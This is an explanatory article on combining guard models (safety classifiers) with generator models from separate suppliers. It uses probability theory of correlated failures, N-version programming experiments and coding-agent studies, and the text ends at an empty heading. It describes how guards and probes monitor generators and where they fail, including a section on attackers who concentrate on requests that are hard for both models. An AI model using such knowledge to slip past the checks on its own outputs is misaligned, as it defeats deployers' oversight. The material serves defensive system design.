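# Pairing guard and generator models from independent suppliers

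## What guard and generator models are, and what makes two suppliers independent

Many AI products use at least two models, a generator and a guard. The generator writes the answer or takes the action that a user asked for. The guard classifies the user's request or the generator's answer as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Engineers also call guards guardrail models, safety classifiers or moderation models. Suppliers are the organisations that train, license or serve the models. The deployer is the organisation that buys from them, combines the guard and generator into one system and is responsible for what it does.

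Developers already train generators to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. A guard gives the deployer a second chance to stop a harmful answer, but it helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the generator. Buying the two models from different companies, which gives a mixed-supplier pair, can make such shared failures less likely. An own-supplier guard comes from the organisation that made the generator.

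### One request at a bank

An imaginary retail bank has a chat assistant. The bank buys its generator from supplier A and its guard from supplier B. It also runs a gateway, software that routes messages between customers and the two models. A customer writes that her brother is in hospital and asks how she can get into his account to pay his rent.

The gateway sends her message to the guard first. Blocking a message at this stage also avoids running the generator. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists the usual targets of this input check: abuse, requests for personal data, and jailbreaks (messages meant to make a generator break its rules). Her question is none of these, so the guard lets it through.

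Supplier A's generator now writes an answer. The answer should explain powers of attorney and tell her which department to call, but it might instead explain how to sign in as her brother. The gateway holds the answer back and sends it to the guard with the question. Output checks are useful in cases like this one, where an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful reply.

The bank can then pass the answer, block it or change it. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Terminology*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that connects guards to applications, describes an output check that can either reject the text, in which case the user gets a fixed refusal, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The bank might mask the brother's account number and leave the rest.

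NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes further checks on the documents a system retrieves and on the calls it makes to other software. An assistant that can move money badly needs the checks on calls. Under the settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, the guard checks streamed answers in chunks of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By default, the system sends each chunk to the screen before checking it, so the bank's customer could read a bad paragraph before the guard's verdict arrived. The deployer also has to decide what happens when the guard returns nothing usable. In the self-checks described on the same page, where the generator does its own checking, a cut-off or unreadable verdict blocks the message.

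A guard can fail by letting harmful content through (a miss) or by blocking harmless content, such as the explanation of powers of attorney (a false refusal). *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formalizes this by defining a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs and a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 0 or 1. The guard is sound if it blocks every output in B that the generator can produce, permissive if it passes every output outside B, and exact if it does both. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. Deployers accept a trade-off between misses and false refusals, and Artificial Analysis suggests that regulated and safety-critical products should lean towards catching more harm, even if that means more false refusals.

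The costly case for the bank is a joint failure: the generator writes the bad answer and the guard misses it.

### Kinds of guard, and what each needs to see

The oldest common design is a small language model that a supplier has trained further, or fine-tuned, on labelled examples. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They took opening prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, generated replies with one of Meta's models, and had Meta's in-house testers label 13,997 prompt-and-reply pairs. They used three quarters of these for training. The model needs only text as input, and it treats requests and replies as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for a later version, also titled *Llama Guard*, shows that the guard receives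 only a user prompt and, optionally, a reply, and returns only "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

A guard of the second kind is a general model, or a model derived from one, that receives the policy along with the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one and contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from examples that people labelled under it. A traditional classifier therefore has to be retrained when the policy changes, while the deployer of a policy-reading guard can edit the policy document instead. The two kinds overlap, since Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as input. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power.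 In some of its own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. In some domains, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the larger model.

Both of these kinds can come from anyone, because text is all they need from the generator. A probe is different. It is a very small classifier that takes as input the generator's activations, the lists of numbers that the generator computes internally as it processes text. In the simplest version, each token *j* of a request with *n* tokens produces a vector **x***ⱼ* at some middle layer of the generator. The probe multiplies each vector by a learned set of weights **w** and averages the results:

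score = (1/*n*) · Σ*ⱼ* **w** · **x***ⱼ*

The system intervenes if the probe's score, after a fixed adjustment, exceeds a threshold. The probe uses vectors the generator already computes, so it adds very little computation. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as guards, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of requests for which the probe's score was inconclusive to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate below that of either alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes were weak on long inputs, which required new designs, and against attackers who adapt to the defence, where the improvements made little difference.

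Supplier A can run a probe on its own generator, and so can a deployer that runs an open-weight generator (one whose parameters are public) on its own machines. Supplier B cannot, because it receives only text through the bank's gateway. If the bank rents its generator as a remote service, any probe on it will almost certainly be A's. Such a probe would also be a poor source of independence whoever trained it, because it relies only on the generator's own representation of the request.

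### One model, one supplier, two suppliers

The cheapest arrangement uses one model in both roles. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes how the toolkit inserts the user's message or the draft answer into a second prompt and asks the same model whether to block it, yes or no. The bank would not need supplier B. But the check works only as well as the model follows that prompt, and NVIDIA recommends a dedicated safety model for production use. The gap in training that led the generator to help the customer impersonate her brother may also affect its judgment of the answer.

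Two models from one supplier can have different weights and tasks but still share a starting point. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes such a pair. The guard, Llama Guard 3, is a small Llama 3 model that Meta fine-tuned for safety classification and then tested as a filter on the largest Llama 3. Both models come from the Llama 3 family, and Llama 3 itself helped label the guard's training data.

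The bank has the third arrangement, two models from two suppliers, which toolkits have made easy to set up. On its self-check page, NVIDIA suggests guards from Meta and Google alongside its own, and switching between them mostly means naming a different model in a configuration file. Suppliers also run guards inside their own services, so even after the bank buys B's guard, A's model may still be paired with a guard from A that the bank never sees.

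### What a second vendor name changes

The bank's arrangement is not necessarily the most independent of these, because "supplier" covers several things that can vary separately. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guard should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to ensure when the guard is itself a large model, because models from different sources can share data, design choices and evaluation methods. The paper is about robots, but this difficulty is not specific to them.

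*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides what models can share into six dimensions. The paper is conceptual and concerns models that write, defend and test software. Its dimensions are useful for sorting evidence about guards, but it doesn't measure guards itself. The table adapts these dimensions to a guard and a generator and adds two layers that matter to a deployer, hosting and ownership.

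| Layer | What guard and generator may share | Does a change of supplier alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public web text, published safety datasets | Usually only in part |
| Lineage | A base model, or a teacher model whose outputs trained both | Only if the two suppliers' models have separate ancestors |
| Training procedure and vendor | Safety-training data, methods, internal tests | Mostly yes, though suppliers also use common public tests |
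| Toolchain | Gateway, system prompts, retrieved documents | No; the deployer controls most of it |
| Method of checking | Both models learned their task statistically | No, if the new guard is also a learned model |
| Standard checked against | The same policy, with the same omissions | Only if the policy changes too |
| Hosting | Cloud company, data centre, network | Only if the guard runs somewhere else |
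| Ownership | Parent company or major investor | Only if the suppliers have separate owners |

According to Ghanem, using a different vendor provides independence in the third layer and part of the second. The suppliers usually still share training data. A small example is the first Llama Guard, which Meta trained using prompts from Anthropic. Lineage (the base and teacher models from which a model descends) is the layer that is hardest to judge from a vendor's name. Supplier B may have built its guard on an open-weight model that supplier A published, or both may have built on a third company's model. The bank would then be buying models from the same family from two suppliers.

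Ghanem recommends using a check that does not learn from examples, where one exists. For instance, a rule that blocks any answer containing a full account number has none of the blind spots that come from training data. But such a rule can't detect whether a paragraph coaches somebody in impersonation, which is why the bank wanted a guard model.

Two suppliers can also share a safety standard that doesn't fit the customer. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested open-source guards on material from simulated attacks and misuse in finance, and the guards missed most of the risks on the researchers' list. The study covers investment firms, brokers and their technology vendors but not retail banks, so it fits the bank only loosely. The same problem still applies. One widely used general standard accepts financial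 advice if it comes with a disclaimer, whereas the rules that bind a financial firm may not. If A trained its generator to that standard and B trained its guard to it, the guard will pass an unsuitable investment tip that carries a disclaimer, even though both models are working as trained. Replacing B with supplier C, whose guard uses the same categories, would change nothing. Writing the bank's own rules into a policy-reading guard might help, but somebody at the bank would still have to notice what the rules leave out, because a guard can only apply the policy it has.

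Unlike the other layers, hosting and ownership have little to do with how either model judges a message. If A and B rent machines from the same cloud company, one outage can stop both. If A buys B, or one investor controls both, a single board may come to decide the price and terms of both models and whether to withdraw them. The guard would classify the customer's question as before, but the bank would no longer have two companies making those decisions separately.

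The vendor name is still some evidence of independence, but weak. Ghanem hypothesizes, but does not test in the paper, that vendor labels predict joint failures less well than measured overlap in data, lineage and training. Ghanem also treats independence as a property of the pair, so B's guard might be quite independent of A's generator but closely tied to C's. If the bank later changes its generator to save money, the guard can become less independent even though the guard itself hasn't changed. Ghanem proposes measuring how often the two models fail together, comparing that with the rate expected if they failed independently, and repeating the exercise whenever either model changes.

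The bank needs to know three things about using separate suppliers for its pair. The first is which errors and attacks that would have affected both models now affect only one. The second is which ones still affect both, because the models learned from the same data, derive from the same earlier model or apply the same incomplete policy. The third is what risks the second company adds, since it sees customers' messages, sets its own terms and can change or withdraw the guard when it chooses.

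## The probability theory of two checks that can fail together

Ghanem proposes comparing how often two models fail together with how often they would if their failures were unrelated. Engineers worked out most of the probability theory behind this comparison between 1985 and 2004, while studying flight software, reactor protection systems and programs that detect network break-ins. They wanted to know how much safety a second, separately built component adds, which is also what the bank needs to know about supplier B's guard.

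### The rate of joint failure

For a single request *x*, let b(*x*) be the probability that the generator answers harmfully. Generators usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Let t(*x*) be the probability that the guard misses a harmful answer to *x* if the generator gives one. The probability that both fail on *x* is then b(*x*)·t(*x*).

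The bank cares about the average over all the requests it receives, with common requests counting for more than rare ones. If E[ ] stands for that average, then

joint failure = E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term on the right is the generator's average rate of harm times the guard's average miss rate. Multiplying the two suppliers' published figures gives only this term. The second term is the covariance, E[(b − E[b])·(t − E[t])]. Expanding this gives E[b·t] − E[b]·E[t], so the equation is true by definition. The covariance is positive if the guard tends to do worse than usual on requests where the generator also does worse than usual, and negative if the guard tends to do better than usual on them.

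The coincident-failure ratio R divides the true rate by the rate that independence predicts:

R = E[b·t] / (E[b]·E[t])

R is 1 if the covariance is zero, above 1 if the models share weaknesses, and below 1 if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Ghanem, who writes the ratio as ρ, also interprets it more practically, as the guard's miss rate on this generator's harmful answers divided by its miss rate on harmful answers from elsewhere. A guard's published miss rate is therefore at best the denominator.

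Multiplying b(*x*) by t(*x*) assumes that, for a given request, the guard's chance of missing harm doesn't depend on which generator wrote the answer. If supplier A's generator phrases its bad answers in a way that B's guard is unusually likely to miss, the joint failure rate will be higher than the product.

Some invented numbers for the bank show how much the covariance can matter. Suppose 10% of requests are hard for both models. On these, the generator writes something harmful 11% of the time and the guard misses 55% of harmful answers. On the other 90%, the rates are 1% and 5%. Now suppose each model still finds 10% of requests hard, with the same rates, but the two groups have no requests in common.

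| Arrangement | Group of requests | Share | b | t | Share × b × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses | Hard for both | 10% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.605% |
| Same weaknesses | All others | 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.045% |
| Separate weaknesses | Hard for the generator | 10% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.055% |
| Separate weaknesses | Hard for the guard | 10% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.055% |
| Separate weaknesses | All others | 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.040% |

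In both arrangements, the generator's average failure rate is 2% and the guard's is 10%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.2% of requests. They actually fail together on 0.65% of requests when they have the same weaknesses (R = 3.25) and 0.15% when they have separate ones (R = 0.75). In a million requests, the generator alone would give 20,000 harmful answers, of which the guard would let through 6,500 in the first arrangement and 1,500 in the second. The bank could not find out which arrangement it had bought by testing each model separately.

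In intermediate cases, each percentage point of all requests that is hard for both models adds 0.05 percentage points to joint failure. If the overlap is 1% of requests, as chance would produce from two groups of 10%, joint failure is 0.2% and R is exactly 1. Independent models can therefore share blind spots, but no more than chance would produce.

### Why inputs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other

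Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered several programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might have taken the job, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of them whose programs would fail on input *x*. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, that is

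E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless every input is equally hard, the teams' programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely that inputs would be equally hard in most applications.

They illustrated this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. It is actually 0.5·(0.4)² + 0.5·(0.6)² = 0.26, because the coins are always tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other. Similarly, a guard and a generator always face the same customer.

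The error from assuming independence can be much larger than this. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a hypothetical population of programs in which a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five of them cut failures by a factor of roughly 100, whereas the independence formula predicted a factor of more than 100,000. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example in which the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, so R is about 110. The ratio is so high because none of the possible programs fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of the traffic, so all the failures fall in the remaining 1%. A good guard and a well-trained generator could easily fail in the same way, rarely and mostly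 on the same unusual requests.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that when one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. His example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than level flight in good weather. Similarly, at the bank, requests that are hard for both models make up only 10% of traffic but produce 55% of the generator's harmful answers. The guard therefore misses 0.55 × 55% + 0.45 × 5% = 32.5% of all harmful answers, over three times its average miss rate.

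A guard and a generator do different jobs, so they aren't two draws from one population of programs, and Eckhardt and Lee's variance doesn't apply to them directly. Ghanem gives a version that does. Suppose some underlying difficulty, such as a language that is rare in both models' training data, raises both b and t. Then the harder of any two requests has b and t at least as high as the easier one's, so the product (b(*x*) − b(*y*))·(t(*x*) − t(*y*)) is never negative. Averaged over random pairs of requests, this product equals twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. The argument assumes that a single kind of difficulty drives both models, which has to be checked. Still, Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, concluded that designs in which one component does the work and another looks for its errors have all the assessment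 problems of duplicated programs, along with some subtler ones.

### Using different methods to separate the weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic partly because every program in their model comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function, θ*A* and θ*B*. The probability that both programs fail is then E[θ*A*]·E[θ*B*] + Cov(θ*A*, θ*B*), where the covariance can be positive or negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, as in the bank's second arrangement.

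Even with a positive covariance, a pair of programs that mixes methods is at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs. Since (θ*A* − θ*B*)² is never negative, E[θ*A*·θ*B*] can't exceed the average of E[θ*A*²] and E[θ*B*²]. For a deployer, this result applies most directly to buying two guards, which do the same job, and only by analogy to pairing a guard with a generator.

Models bought from two different companies may still be built with similar methods. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses "separation" to mean keeping two components, or the teams that build them, away from common causes of failure. The best result to expect from separation is independence (R = 1), and any remaining shared influence pushes R above 1. Two suppliers are separate in this sense even if they train similar models on similar text. To get R below 1, the deployer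 has to make the components respond differently to the influences they can't avoid sharing, ideally by using knowledge of each one's weaknesses. If the bank found that A's generator handled investment tips poorly, it could choose a guard that is especially strong on financial rules, even if mediocre on other subjects.

In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found one negative correlation in experimental data, but the case was rather contrived, and finding it took dozens of programs written by the two methods. A deployer who claims that R is below 1 should therefore support the claim with measurements.

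A more independent guard can also be a worse one. In the bank's first arrangement, the guard misses 10% of harmful answers on average and 32.5% of those the generator writes. A perfectly independent guard that missed 32.5% of all harmful answers would give the same joint failure rate, 0.65%. If the bank's only independent option misses 40%, the bank should keep its current guard, even though the current pair's R is 3.25. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, and add that the best pair may contain neither of the two best components.

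### How correlation shrinks the gain from a second filter

Researchers who test guards often report a correlation in place of R. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that read the same inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful inputs that get past each filter, the share that gets past both is

p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

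Here φ is the correlation between the two filters' failures, and the formula is exact for any two yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the bank runs A's own guard as well as B's, and each misses 10% of harmful content. The share that gets past both is 1% when φ = 0, 5.5% when φ = 0.5, and 9.1% when φ = 0.9. It reaches 10%, the miss rate of one guard alone, only when φ = 1.

So correlation reduces the benefit of a second filter, but removes it only if the second filter fails every time the first does. The benefit is p₁ multiplied by the chance that the second filter catches something the first has missed. Even at φ = 0.9, the second filter catches 9% of what the first lets through. The bank would have to decide whether that is worth the price, the delay and the additional false refusals.

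The formula also works for the generator and guard if p₁ is the rate at which the generator writes harm. Dividing it by p₁·p₂ links the two measures:

R = 1 + φ·√((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁·p₂))

With the bank's averages of 2% and 10%, the square root is exactly 21, so R = 3.25 corresponds to a φ of about 0.11. This correlation more than triples the number of joint failures compared with independence, though many readers would consider 0.11 close enough to independent. The effect grows as failures become rarer.

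φ has another awkward property. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it can't reach 1 unless both filters fail equally often, which makes raw values hard to compare across pairs. In the bank's case the maximum is about 0.43, even if the guard misses every harmful answer that the generator writes. They also note that the formula assumes both filters see the same input side by side. Real systems usually run one after the other, and a filter that rewrites a message changes what the next one has to judge.

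### False refusals add up

If either the generator or the guard can stop a message, their mistakes on harmless content accumulate. Suppose the generator wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests and the guard wrongly blocks 3%. If these mistakes are independent, a harmless request gets through with probability 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93.1%, so the combined rate of false refusals is about 6.9%. In a million harmless requests, adding the guard raises the number of false refusals from 40,000 to about 69,000.

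On harmless content, the deployer wants the two models' mistakes to overlap. If the guard blocked only messages that the generator would have refused anyway, the combined rate of mistaken refusals would stay at 4%. If the two never made the same mistake, it would be 7%. The ideal pair would fail on different harmful requests and on the same harmless ones. Different training data and methods will probably make the models disagree about both, so a mixed-supplier pair may gain some safety but also refuse more of its customers' harmless requests.

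Seven independent filters that each block 3% of harmless messages would together block about 19% of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate measurements of seven real safeguards to estimate that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of the harmless test prompts. When they assembled the stack, it refused 83%.

A deployer with two guards can reduce false refusals by blocking only when both flag the content. If the guards' errors are independent, false refusal rates of 4% and 3% combine to 0.12%. But harmful content now gets through if either guard misses it, which happens 19% of the time when each guard misses 10%. No rule for combining the two verdicts improves both kinds of error over the better guard alone unless the guards provide different information.

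### When an attacker chooses the requests

Every average so far depends on the mix of requests. Ordinary customers supply a fairly stable mix, but an attacker can send whatever works. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about pairs of intrusion detectors, observe that attackers control the mix of attacks and, once they find a hole, may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. The defender should therefore look at different probabilities, but Littlewood and Strigini still think probability is the right tool, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will try or when.

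In the bank's first arrangement, an attacker who has discovered which requests are hard for both models will send only those. The joint failure rate per attempt becomes 0.11 × 0.55 = 6.05%, about thirty times the rate predicted from the averages. In the second arrangement, no group of requests is hard for both models, and the attacker can achieve at most 0.55%. Separate weaknesses therefore cut joint failures by a factor of about four for ordinary traffic and eleven for this attacker. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts is 96% in the first arrangement and 24% in the second.

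R doesn't reflect this. Among the requests that are hard for both models, b and t don't vary, so the covariance is zero and R equals 1. A team that tested the pair only on these requests would correctly report that the models fail independently there, even though 6% of its test prompts produced harm that the guard missed. R can reveal weaknesses that the models share across a given mix of requests, but it doesn't measure how safe the pair is, and a value computed from customer traffic is little help in predicting how the pair would perform under attack.

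Littlewood and Strigini's remedy is to measure each component by category of attack. If P(C*ᵢ*) is the share of inputs in category *i*, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates within it, then

joint failure = Σ*ᵢ* P(C*ᵢ*)·(p₁|*ᵢ* · p₂|*ᵢ* + Cov*ᵢ*)

If the categories are narrow enough that at least one component fails at a constant rate within each, the covariances are zero and the deployer can multiply the two failure rates within each category. An attacker can change the shares P(C*ᵢ*), so the category with the largest product deserves more attention than the total. If the deployer can't rule out covariance within a category, the joint failure rate there still can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. That limit is 11% for the requests that are hard for both of the bank's models.

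This only covers categories that somebody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini call the underlying functions unknowable in practice, because they would have to describe every possible attack in minute detail. Attackers on language models can also write new prompts with a particular defence in mind, so Alotaibi and Ahmed treat an attack on the whole stack as something to measure separately.

### Finding R for a real pair

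These formulas do not give the value of R for supplier A's generator and supplier B's guard. The theorems concern averages over all the programs that a method might have produced, but the bank has only one pair, which could be much better or worse than average. Estimating θ(*x*) would require many separately developed guards to judge the same request. The suppliers' organisational independence cannot replace that estimate, although the IEEE 1012 standard for software verification defines independence in organisational terms.

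Hardware engineers faced with the same gap have used the β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has also made the others fail. The equivalent for the bank is the 32.5% of the generator's harmful answers that the guard misses. Littlewood cites earlier work in which the β-factors supported by some data ran from 0.07 to 0.4, a wide range even for hardware. Experiments on software, such as Knight and Leveson's in 1986, have mostly found R above 1. More recently, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 programs written by AI agents and counted 429 inputs on which at least two failed, while independence predicted about 115. The ratio is 3.7, but the programs all solved one geometric task, so it can't be used as an estimate for a guard.

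The bank could measure R itself by having people read answers until they had found, say, 200 harmful ones. If 2% of answers are harmful, that means reading about 10,000. If the guard missed 32.5% of the 200, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points either way. Assuming the guard's general miss rate is known to be 10%, R would then be between 2.6 and 3.9, which is precise enough to rule out independence. With a better generator that does harm once in 10,000 requests, people would have to read about two million answers to find 200 harmful ones.

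The alternative is to test the pair as a single unit and ignore R. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 representative demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Making the demands representative is difficult because nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet.

Either result can also go out of date as the models improve. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Suppose both of the bank's suppliers eliminate every failure on the easy 90% of requests but make no progress on the 10% that are hard for both. The generator's average rate of harm falls from 2% to 1.1% and the guard's miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, so both error rates nearly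 halve. Joint failure falls only from 0.65% to 0.605%, and R rises to 10. Littlewood and colleagues conservatively advise treating software that has been fixed as a new program and counting only its failure-free running since the fix.

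## Experiments on whether models from different suppliers make the same errors

Measuring R for a real pair takes a lot of work, and researchers have more often studied the easier question of whether programs or models from separate makers make errors on the same inputs. They have mostly used tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems and multiple-choice exams. None of these experiments pairs a generator with a guard, so their results apply only indirectly to supplier A and supplier B.

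### Twenty-seven programs from two universities

By the early 1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs to catch each other's mistakes. The Airbus A310, for instance, ran two in its slat and flap controls. The argument for this approach assumed that the programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

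Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from a trusted reference program's.

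The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repetition.

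The two universities are the closest equivalent to two suppliers in this experiment. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both universities. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates predict about two if the programs fail independently.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for only one of the two angles that would show it. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification was clear on both points. In a questionnaire,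 the students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and some of his former students objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs written using a process close to the one the critics favoured. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

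The reply also reports that the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 0.004%. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, the factor would have been around 600 if they had failed independently. A deployer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs, but would have greatly overestimated how much they improved safety.

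Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce those that cause correlated failures.

### The same task given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. Their 69 attempts at the original specification used five agents, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the 200-test screening failed together nearly four times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent.

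Most of these programs were very reliable, and 27 never failed in a million inputs. The rest failed mostly on two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from several companies made this mistake.

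Using different agents made identical failures slightly less common. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs written by the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs (34 of 52), compared with 55% of pairs written by different agents (87 of 158). Agents don't correspond exactly to suppliers, because two of the five ran Google models. The choice of agent made a much bigger difference to quality. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so with hindsight a buyer would have done best to use Codex alone on this task.

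Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence that using several versions is worthwhile. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of all failures by individual programs. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173, so voting helped the others much less.

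The remaining 131 failures seem to come almost entirely from mistakes the programs shared. Voting among three programs could correct a mistake made by one of them, but not the same mistake made by two. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and a random group of three contains at least two of these about 31% of the time. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and 31% of 419 is about 130.

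The agents and the students all worked from the same specification, which could have led them to similar mistakes. Shape of Code says people often suggest this, but its author knows of no published study that tests it. Ron and colleagues did trace some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles. For the bank, the equivalent would be two suppliers training their models on the same vaguely worded safety policy.

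### How much of the possible gain survives

One geometric problem is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, and discarded programs that couldn't pass three basic tests.

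For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T when failures are independent. They divided the difference by its standard deviation to get a score, which equals φ times √(T − 1). The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04. With ten such tests per problem, that is a φ of about 0.7, or somewhat more if the three screening tests don't count. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower 0.11 in the bank's invented example, because the study only compared programs that had each failed at least one test on the same problem.

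The score rose to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Using different models also made the most difference on edge cases, where pairs from different models scored 0.78 lower than pairs from the same model, compared with 0.36 lower on ordinary tests. Changing the prompt made almost no difference on either kind of test, so a deployer probably can't get an independent check just by rewording the instructions to the same model.

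To find out what this costs in practice, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and calculated

effectiveness = (reliability of the group − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if the programs' errors were independent, and 0 means that it didn't help at all. Across all combinations, groups of three scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.24. The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and the average group of five did so 91% of the time. With independent errors, groups of five would have reached about 95%.

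The models compared in these results aren't always from different suppliers. The twelve models came from six suppliers, and the study doesn't report a separate figure for models from different suppliers. Individual pairs varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and, in groups of three, the highest effectiveness, at 0.59. However, the most reliable combination was GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, both from OpenAI. It solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

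Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used only totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two models with a shared weakness can therefore look independent on a small test set if the weakness happens to cause errors on different inputs. For the bank, a low φ on a few hundred test prompts would be weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

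### Agreement on the same wrong answer

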